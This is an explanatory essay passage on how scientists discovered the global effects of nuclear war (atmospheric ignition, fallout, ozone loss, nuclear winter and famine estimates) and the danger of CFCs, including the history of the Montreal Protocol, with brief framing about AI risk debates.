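It is also unclear how many harmless technologies and false alarms belong in the count. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* suggests that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, which makes sense only if nearly every small improvement counts as an invention. Freitas-Groff's figure of 5% for the next threatening invention came from a class of nine. Most of the gap between these numbers comes from what each author chose to count.

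Finally, the two sides disagree about whether the record of earlier technologies applies to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an explosion of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. A defender of rapid progress could accept this and still expect no more danger overall, since twice the yearly risk for half as many years gives about the same total. Bostrom worries that a leading developer in a race might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. Narayanan and Kapoor expect advanced AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and if they are right, the way societies handled earlier technologies is a much better guide to AI.

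## When the worldwide effects of nuclear weapons were discovered

The people who built the first nuclear weapons knew that one bomb could destroy a city, but they knew much less about what a large nuclear war would do to countries that weren't attacked. Scientists worked that out over the next four decades, often while studying something else. This history is relevant to the claim that only nuclear weapons have catastrophic potential, because people usually treat them as the technology whose danger was obvious from the start.

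### Whether the air could burn

The bomb's designers investigated one possible worldwide effect before the first test, and it turned out not to exist. In 1942, Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and the reaction could then spread around the planet. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the idea to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

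The reaction spreads only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Very hot air loses energy fast because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air around it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report of August 1946, since declassified. Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily. They found that the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety margin was thinnest at extreme temperatures, which only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have produced.

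"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", written in 1946, a year after the first test, concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread. It left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it called for more work because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Edward Teller, who co-wrote it, had told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. In 1979 two physicists at the American weapons laboratory in Livermore ruled out a self-spreading nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or the oceans under any circumstances.

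The wartime physicists therefore correctly answered a question in their own field. The effects they missed depended on coral, atmospheric chemistry and smoke.

### Castle Bravo

The United States set off Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its unexpectedly large yield of 15 megatons was roughly 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The device stood on an islet in a coral reef, so the fireball sucked up rock and soil and made them radioactive. A Soviet test in 1961 was more than three times as powerful but produced far less fallout, because its fireball never touched the ground.

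Around six hours after the explosion, a fine ash began to fall on Rongelap Atoll, about 100 miles downwind, and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. American forces evacuated more than 230 people from the islands but took two days to remove the people of Rongelap. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for 55% of all cancers among the 82 people exposed there and on nearby Ailinginae.

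The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. Its 23 crew members received a dose of about 290 roentgens, when the limit for American atomic workers was 3.9. One of them died that September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have aggravated.

American research projects had been studying fallout since 1949, but its scale surprised the planners. The Bravo test contaminated about 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975), published by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes it as the test that did most to show how a war could kill people far beyond the reach of blast and fire. The American government tried to keep the details secret but failed once the *Lucky Dragon* returned to port with a sick crew. The protests that followed helped lead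 to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

Bravo did not show that fallout could cause a global catastrophe. Most of the contamination from a war would stay fairly close to the targets, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called the idea that fallout would eliminate all life "far-fetched". In the same publication, the agency listed other surprises from the testing years. In 1962 an explosion 250 miles above the Pacific created a belt of charged particles that crippled several satellites, and high-altitude tests blacked out radio communications for hours up to 600 miles away. The agency concluded that many of the important discoveries about nuclear effects had come "not through deliberate scientific inquiry but by accident".

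### Ozone and the supersonic airliner

Around 1970, aircraft makers planned to build hundreds of supersonic airliners that would fly in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Paul Crutzen and the American chemist Harold Johnston independently realised that nitrogen oxides from the engines would destroy ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

Nuclear fireballs produce the same compounds, because they heat air to extreme temperatures and the air then cools quickly. One estimate was 5,000 tons of nitric oxide per megaton. In 1973 Foley and Ruderman pointed out that megaton-sized explosions would carry the nitric oxide into the stratosphere. A year later Hampson suggested that an all-out war between the superpowers might destroy nearly the whole ozone layer.

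The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate. The Academy's 1975 study assumed a war with 10,000 megatons of explosions. It estimated that the northern hemisphere would lose 30–70% of its ozone and the southern hemisphere 20–40%, and that recovery would take roughly three to ten years. People in temperate countries would get incapacitating sunburn, and skin cancer would rise by 3–30% for 40 years in the northern middle latitudes. The study also allowed for cooling, from a negligible amount to a few degrees, and one degree would be enough to end commercial wheat growing in Canada.

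This was a new kind of danger because it would have reached countries on the other side of the world from the fighting. But the estimate applied to arsenals full of very large bombs, while recent studies of nuclear war mostly assume weapons of 100 kilotons (0.1 megatons) or less. Scientists still expect ozone loss after a large war, but they now attribute it to smoke as well as nitrogen oxides.

The 1975 study covered dust but not smoke. It compared the likely quantity of dust with that from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and predicted little more than the slight cooling that followed that eruption.

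### How smoke went unnoticed until 1982

Researchers overlooked smoke partly because of a decision about targeting. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to a 1985 report, describes a debate among nuclear strategists in the 1950s and early 1960s over whether to count on blast or fire to destroy a target. They chose blast because every explosion was certain to produce it, and treated fire as secondary. Those who did study fires focused on burning and heat and did not ask where the smoke would go.

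In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the sky with dust. William Moran saw a parallel with the dust from nuclear explosions and got the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, to look at the subject again. Richard Turco and several colleagues applied methods from the asteroid work to nuclear dust.

Meanwhile, the Swedish journal *Ambio* had invited Crutzen to write about the environmental effects of nuclear war. He told Gräslund (2000), in *Interview with Paul Crutzen*, that he didn't want to at first because he assumed everybody would already be dead. He had been studying smoke from forest and savannah fires in the tropics, and it occurred to him "totally by chance" that burning cities and oil refineries would also fill the air with soot. He and John Birks published their paper in June 1982, 37 years after Hiroshima.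 Turco had already described their draft to a National Research Council panel that April. In 1983, Turco and his colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published estimates of how smoke and dust together would affect the climate, an effect that became known as nuclear winter.

By then the United States and the Soviet Union had built tens of thousands of warheads. Their planners had studied whether a bomb would destroy its target, but nobody was responsible for studying what the smoke would do to harvests on another continent. Similar oversights seem likely with other technologies, because developers test a technology for its intended purpose and may have neither the expertise nor a reason to look for harm elsewhere.

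This history gives some support to defenders of the weak form of the uniqueness claim, who trust ordinary science to catch such dangers in time. Open research discovered nuclear winter before anyone fought a large nuclear war, and because Turco's group was already studying dust, somebody would probably have thought of smoke soon even without Crutzen. But researchers had 37 years to find the effect only because no such war happened first. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in a full nuclear exchange in 1962, the leaders who ordered it would have known nothing about nuclear winter.

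### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave that follows puts out some of these fires but starts others among the rubble. If there is enough to burn and the weather is favourable, the fires merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises in a single powerful column and carries soot with it.

The next step, whether the soot reaches the stratosphere, matters most. Soot that stays in the lower atmosphere comes down within days or weeks, largely because rain washes it out. The stratosphere has no rain and its air mixes very slowly from top to bottom, so soot can remain there for years. Black particles also absorb sunlight and warm the air around them, which lifts them higher. Satellites recorded this on a small scale when smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 rose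 and circled the world for months.

A thick enough layer of soot dims sunlight over the whole planet. Land cools quickly and oceans more slowly. Rainfall declines, growing seasons shorten and crops fail in countries that took no part in the war.

Xia and colleagues (2022) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They ran six scenarios, in which surface temperatures fell by 1 to 16 °C, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. During the last Ice Age, the world was about 5 °C colder than it is now. The first five rows show wars between India and Pakistan. The last shows a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with strikes on China as well. The final column gives the share of the study's 6.7 billion people who starve.

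| Weapons used on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Starved by end of year two | Share starved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
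| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

On these figures, famine alone passes the 10% threshold between 5 and 16 million tonnes of soot. Even in the largest war, the bombs themselves kill about 5% of the population, so nuclear weapons reach that threshold only if indirect effects kill at least as many more.

The famine estimates also depend heavily on political assumptions about how survivors use and share food. Xia and colleagues assume that all international trade in food stops, that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people, and that each country then keeps as many of its own people alive as it can. Under these assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot would starve 2.5 billion people. They also calculated that the same amount of soot would leave enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally around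 the world, though such cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war.

The largest scenario is probably too large for today's arsenals, because it puts 4,400 weapons on cities and SIPRI counts only 4,012 on missiles and aircraft worldwide. If the amount of soot is proportional to the number of weapons, a war with 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes. It would produce less if many of the warheads hit missile silos instead of cities, but even a quarter of that amount would still reach the 16 million tonnes of the second scenario.

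### How high the soot would rise

The strongest criticism comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the smallest of these wars, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, but modelled the fires in detail instead of assuming how much soot they would produce. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes, not far below the usual figure of 5 million. More importantly, nearly all of the soot stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

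They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and found climate effects similar to those in earlier studies. So both sides broadly agree about the effects of soot once it is high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two camps, traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow.

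*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a study from Livermore, suggests that global cooling after such an exchange depends on how much fuel the fires consume. In its simulations, fires that consumed 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre had no effect on the global climate. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 firestorms at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. It is uncertain which fuel load is closer to that of a modern city, because researchers have mapped the fuel in forests much better than the fuel in towns.

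Researchers also disagree about the effect of moisture. When water vapour condenses in a rising plume, it releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. In a later study of firestorms, researchers criticized the Los Alamos team for leaving this out. But condensation also makes rain, which can wash soot out of the air, and nobody knows how much it would remove.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. In the 1980s Sagan argued that nuclear winter made a first strike self-defeating, since the attacker's own harvests would fail. Teller, who had once worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, called Sagan a "propagandizer" and said there were too many uncertainties to know. Ross thinks that institutional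 interests shaped these judgements, though he accepts that the critics are sometimes right. This split between institutions is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but it isn't evidence of how high smoke rises. The Livermore result also fits it poorly, since a weapons laboratory found cooling under some conditions.

Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no new modelling, left out radioactive fallout and did not decide between the two camps. It found the uncertainty greatest for fires and their emissions, and for how food supplies and societies would respond. It criticised earlier studies for assuming unrealistically large wars, and thought a country would more likely use around half of its arsenal than all of it. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads.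 The committee recommended that research groups run their models on the same set of wars and compare the results, a method climate scientists have used for decades.

The critics' case is weaker as an argument about global catastrophe than it may look. Reisner and colleagues modelled a war with 100 small bombs, which falls short of the 10% threshold even on the estimates of Xia and colleagues, and their result may not hold for 2,000 larger bombs. But if they are right about how city fires behave, the famine estimates for bigger wars are probably too high as well. A large war could still pass the threshold because radiation, disease and the collapse of trade and medical care would kill many of the survivors. There is less evidence about these deaths than about soot, because they depend on how societies would behave after a disaster that none has experienced.

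A United Nations panel is now reviewing the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of this kind since 1988. The General Assembly voted for it in December 2024 with 144 countries in favour, while Britain, France and Russia voted against, according to the campaign group UNA-UK. Its 21 members include Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos. One of its leaders, Tomonaga, told Jiji Press, in *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Most of the evidence does not support a claim that strong, and Crutzen himself thought that a nuclear war could not kill everyone. The panel held a public consultation in New York in April 2026, described in Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026), and its report is due in 2027. Much of its work is examining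 existing papers, so it may clarify the dispute about soot but be unable to settle it.

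## How the danger of CFCs was found and controlled

People used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for more than forty years before anybody suspected that they could damage the ozone layer. CFCs were already leaking into the air when chemists worked out the danger, whereas nuclear winter was a prediction about a war that had not happened. The discovery depended on a series of separate projects, most of which had nothing to do with refrigerators or spray cans, and some of which might easily not have happened.

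### A gas that passed every test

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked, and some of which could catch fire. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer who had earlier introduced leaded petrol, led the search for a safer refrigerant. His team settled on a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs have low toxicity and don't burn, which Midgley demonstrated to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some of the compound and blowing out a candle with it.

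Chemists soon invented half a dozen more CFCs and found other uses for them, such as cleaning electronics, making foam and propelling hairspray. The industry was worth $8 billion in the United States alone by the 1960s, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021).

More careful testing would probably not have revealed the danger of CFCs, because testers were looking at what a refrigerant did in a room. CFCs react with almost nothing, which makes them safe in a room but also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

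### The dispute over supersonic aircraft

Ozone forms when ultraviolet light splits an oxygen molecule (O₂) and each of the freed atoms joins another molecule to make O₃. In 1970 Paul Crutzen showed that nitrogen oxides help to determine how much of it the stratosphere holds. They come mostly from nitrous oxide, a long-lived gas that soil bacteria give off, and they destroy ozone in two steps:

- NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂
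- NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second reaction regenerates the nitric oxide (NO) that the first used up, so NO acts as a catalyst, and a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone.

In a paper published in August 1971, Harold Johnston calculated that the exhaust of a large supersonic fleet could cut the ozone shield by about half. Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner that March, mainly because of its cost and noise, and ozone played little part. Johnston's figure was controversial, later estimates were much lower, and airlines never flew more than a handful of Concordes.

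Still, the American government responded to the dispute with a large research programme on the stratosphere. It paid chemists to measure reactions that hardly anyone had cared about before. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone found that chlorine destroys ozone in a similar cycle. They were interested in chlorine from volcanoes and the planned space shuttle's rockets, and did not connect it with CFCs.

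### Where the gas goes

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, invented a detector that could pick up a few dozen molecules of a CFC among a trillion molecules of air. He used it to find CFC-11, which has no known natural source, near his home in western Ireland. In 1971 he took the detector on a research ship, the *Shackleton*, from England to Antarctica and found the gas in every air sample.

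The northern hemisphere's air then contained only about 70 parts per trillion of CFC-11, but this meant that the atmosphere held roughly as much of the gas as manufacturers had ever made, so hardly anything was removing it. Lovelock thought the gas would be useful for tracing the movement of air, and in 1973 he wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard.

F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what would eventually happen to the CFCs in the atmosphere. He had studied radioactive tracers for the US Atomic Energy Commission since 1956, and in 1973 he added the question to his yearly grant proposal. According to his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (Rowland, 1995), the commission agreed on condition that he pay for the work out of money meant for radioactivity research. Mario Molina, who joined his group that year, picked the topic from several Rowland offered.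 Neither had much experience in atmospheric chemistry.

They first looked for anything that might remove CFC-11 (CCl₃F) from the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured molecules, but CFC-11 is colourless. It doesn't dissolve easily, so rain doesn't wash it out. Hydroxyl radicals, the reactive fragments that clean most pollutants out of the air, attack almost any compound with a carbon-hydrogen bond, but CFC-11 contains no hydrogen.

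The molecule therefore drifts about until it happens to rise to 25 or 30 kilometres. Below that height, ozone and ordinary oxygen screen out the ultraviolet light that could break it. Above most of the ozone, the light gets through and knocks off a chlorine atom, which starts the cycle that Stolarski and Cicerone had found:

- CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl
- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

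The last two reactions together turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules (O + O₃ → 2 O₂). This destroys the ozone molecule and also uses up an oxygen atom that might otherwise have formed another. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can repeat the process.

A chlorine atom is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane. When it does react with methane, it forms hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone, but other reactions later free the chlorine. Rowland estimated that a single chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules, which suggests that it goes through this cycle many times before leaving the stratosphere.

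Industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. Since only a small fraction of the gas is high enough in the atmosphere to break up at any moment, Rowland and Molina calculated that an average molecule of CFC-11 would last 40 to 55 years, and one of CFC-12, the other common type, 75 to 150. Current estimates are 52 and 102 years. At those rates, about 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 in the air would remain 50 years after emissions stopped. Waiting for clear damage before acting would therefore mean living with that damage for several generations.

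Rowland and Molina published in June 1974 and got little response. At a later meeting of the American Chemical Society, they called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hairspray, and this attracted attention. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amount of CFC-11 at each height closely matched the calculations. This confirmed that the gas reached the stratosphere and broke up there, but nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

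### The hole nobody had predicted

The theory predicted a slow, worldwide loss of ozone, mostly at a height of about 40 kilometres. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the world would lose 5–9% of its ozone in 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate.

Three years later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone readings from Halley Bay, a research station on the Antarctic coast. In the 1960s the average amount of ozone overhead in October had been 300 to 320 Dobson units. By 1984 it was below 200, a fall of more than a third. The three scientists suggested that CFCs were the cause.

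They could recognise the fall only because the station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s. British scientists had set it up for the International Geophysical Year, a research effort in 1957–58, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Gordon Dobson, who designed the instrument and gave his name to the unit, expected ozone over Halley Bay to peak in early spring, as it does in the Arctic, but it stayed level until November. He realised that a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, was keeping ozone-rich air out until the winds broke down in late spring. Without those early readings, someone who saw low ozone there in 1984 might have taken it for a natural feature of the place.

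*The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) describes the ozone loss as unexpected in its size, timing, location and season. It occurred in the lower stratosphere, where no study had predicted any sensitivity to chlorine. It was also over Antarctica, far from the source of most CFCs, since about 95% of CFC-11 came from the northern hemisphere. The distance was easy to explain, because a CFC molecule takes about 15 months to cross from one hemisphere to the other and lasts for decades, so the gas spreads almost evenly around the world.

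It was harder to explain how chlorine could destroy ozone there at all. Most chlorine in the lower stratosphere is in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which don't attack ozone. The cycle that Rowland and Molina described also needs free oxygen atoms, and the weak sunlight of the polar spring produces very few.

The cold turned out to be the answer. During the Antarctic winter, the vortex isolates the air over the pole, which stays below −80 °C from mid-May to mid-October at a height of 20 kilometres. Thin clouds form even though the stratosphere is extremely dry. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react with each other and release chlorine gas:

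- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns, ordinary visible light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and a different cycle begins:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (twice)
- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
- Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

Overall, the cycle turns two ozone molecules into three oxygen molecules (2 O₃ → 3 O₂) without requiring free oxygen atoms. A related cycle involving bromine adds to the loss. Together they destroy 1–2% of the ozone per day from late August, and by early October almost none remains between 16 and 20 kilometres. The Arctic has similar amounts of chlorine but warmer winters, so its losses are smaller and vary more from year to year.

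Explorers had reported these clouds around the beginning of the twentieth century, but nobody had thought they mattered for ozone. The 1982 forecast therefore left out the most important process over Antarctica and underestimated the ozone loss. Rowland and Molina had correctly identified CFCs as a threat, but nobody had foreseen where they would do the most damage, or how soon.

### The satellite readings marked as doubtful

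NASA's software marked satellite ozone readings below 180 Dobson units as probable errors but kept them. This contradicts a popular story that an American satellite had detected the hole for years, but NASA had programmed its computers to throw away such low readings. Rowland gives the satellite's lowest October values as 250 units in 1979 and 175 in 1983, so the readings would have fallen below the limit only a year or two before the British paper.

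NASA's scientists noticed the flagged readings in 1984 and compared them with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station had mistakenly reported normal values, which gave them good reason to suspect the satellite. They were still working on the problem when Farman and his colleagues published their findings in May 1985. The satellite data soon showed that the ozone loss covered the whole south polar region. By 1992 the ozone hole was about as large as North America.

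NASA's team would probably have reported the ozone hole within a year or so even if nobody had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay, so the discovery depended less on those measurements than the popular version suggests.

### Spray cans and DuPont

Spray cans were an obvious place to start cutting CFCs, because they accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976 and people could do without most of them. Many Americans stopped buying them. The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries banned CFCs in most sprays, and by 1978 North American companies used them only in products that regulators considered essential, such as medical sprays. Most other countries did nothing, and over the next decade growth in other uses cancelled out the reduction.

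The manufacturers opposed further controls. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1970s it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard, and argued that no such evidence existed. The companies pointed out that the case against CFCs rested on calculations and that nobody had observed any loss of ozone, which was true until 1985. The lack of observations was a poor reason to wait, because CFCs last a century in the atmosphere. DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely.

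In 1986 DuPont reversed its position and supported an international limit on CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman still told a group of senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

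DuPont's motives were probably mixed. The new evidence was strong, and the company had publicly promised to act on it. It also had commercial reasons to prefer a treaty. A purely American law would have helped its foreign competitors, and with its good research laboratories DuPont could hope to sell replacements at a higher price than CFCs, which had become a cheap commodity. It is hard to say how much each motive mattered. Because a few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, DuPont's change of mind had a big effect.

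### The Montreal Protocol

Governments began negotiating before anyone had reported the ozone hole. In March 1985, two months before the Halley Bay paper, 27 countries and the European Community agreed to the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, which 26 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, set those limits. Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole, which Douglass and colleagues describe as a "vivid backdrop" to the talks.

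The original protocol would not have solved the problem, because it only required industrial countries to halve their production of CFCs by the end of the century. CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that halving emissions mostly slows their build-up. The protocol worked because its members could tighten it as they learned more. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries, which had ten extra years to comply. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty gave those countries a strong reason to join, and the protocol became the first UN treaty that every country ratified.

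Substitutes appeared faster than the industry had led people to expect. In 1988 American food packers agreed to give up CFC-12 within a year. After a year of research, AT&T developed a cleaning fluid made from plant extracts that could replace half of the CFC-113 used as a solvent. Manufacturers also turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). Because these contain hydrogen, hydroxyl radicals can break them down in the lower atmosphere, so much less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. HCFC-22 lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere and does about 3% as much damage to ozone as the same mass of CFC-11.

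These were a stopgap, and the treaty is phasing them out as well. Their successors, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce those too.

By 2010, the treaty had banned CFC-11 worldwide for nearly all uses that release it. In 2018, scientists who track the gas in the air reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found that foam makers were still using it, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (2019) estimates that the extra gas had probably had a very small effect by then. The main worry was that, because foam releases CFC-11 slowly, the factories might have made about six times as much as had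 escaped. If so, and if they took ten years to stop, the ozone layer's recovery would be delayed by about two years.

Somebody broke the rules on CFCs, and others detected the violation within a few years by measuring the air. It would not have shown up in governments' own production figures.

### What acting in 1975 would have gained

Thirteen years passed between Rowland and Molina's warning and the Montreal Protocol. Willi and colleagues estimated the harm from that delay by imagining that the whole world had started to replace CFCs in 1975 with whatever was feasible at the time, at the pace that countries later managed under the treaty. In this scenario, spray makers give up almost all CFCs in 1975, makers of insulating foam halve their use, and better maintenance reduces leaks from refrigerators and air conditioners. Some use continues until the actual treaty ends it.

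To compare this with what happened, they added up the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighted by how much ozone each can destroy.

| | Middle latitudes | Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| Peak level of chlorine and bromine | About 20% lower | About 30% lower |
| Year in which the world actually reached that lower level | About 1987 | About 1985 |
| Recovery | About 20 years sooner | About 25 years sooner |

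Worldwide ozone loss would have stayed well below the 5% it reached in the 1990s. The climate would also have benefited, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, as Veerabhadran Ramanathan pointed out in 1975. The emissions avoided between 1975 and 2000 would have been equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 16% of all the carbon dioxide people emitted in those years.

But a smaller, shallower hole would have formed even with this prompt response. By 1974 the world had already released so much CFC, and had so much more sealed inside refrigerators and foam, that chlorine over Antarctica would still have reached about the level it was at when Farman and his colleagues reported the hole. Ordinary scientific work therefore identified the danger too late to prevent this part of the damage, even though Rowland and Molina worked out the problem more than a decade before anyone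 saw the hole.

Willi and colleagues describe their assumptions as conservative, and some are. They ignore HFC-134a, for example, which chemists had developed and tested in the 1970s. Other assumptions are generous, because engineers invented some of the measures only in the late 1980s, when they knew a treaty was coming, and because the whole world would have had to act on a theory that many scientists still doubted. Willi and colleagues accept that delay was not unreasonable, since forecasts then put noticeable losses in the middle of the twenty-first century. Most of the gain, however, comes from CFC-11 and CFC-12, above all from their use in spray cans, where North America had shown by 1978 that companies could replace them.

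### The ozone layer now

At a meeting of the treaty's members in Kigali in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the protocol, put the share of ozone-depleting substances phased out so far at 99.5%. The atmosphere is responding slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* explains that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000, and that about a third of the excess over the level before the hole has since gone. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency.)

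According to the 2022 scientific assessment, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Scientists review the evidence every four years, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next full report for release at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was much bigger. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, ranked it seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season.

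Chlorine levels hardly change in a year, so the difference came almost entirely from the weather. The polar vortex was unusually strong and wide in 2026, so the clouds could form over a larger area. Paul Newman, a long-time leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000. That comparison is better evidence of recovery than the small hole of 2025.

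The ozone layer may now recover more slowly because the treaty does not limit feedstocks, the ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% of these substances would leak and that production would decline, but their use as feedstocks grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, partly to make plastics for car batteries and replacements for HFCs. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical leak at 3.6%.

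If that continues, they expect chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes to return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066. These dates are later than WMO's 2040 date for most of the world because they are for the chemicals, not the ozone, which will recover sooner, partly because of climate change. Susan Solomon, a co-author of Reimann's who helped explain the Antarctic hole, calls the feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*.

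The monitoring network that could detect such leaks is also shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At the Kigali meeting, governments discussed new stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how countries would run them.

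### Luck and skill

Several people found their part of the answer by chance, but in most cases someone else was close to finding it too. Stolarski and Cicerone already knew how chlorine destroys ozone, so once Lovelock had published his measurements, another chemist would probably have connected the two findings within a few years. Lovelock may have been harder to replace, because his detector was far more sensitive than any other available and nobody had a practical reason to look for 70 parts per trillion of a gas thought to be harmless.

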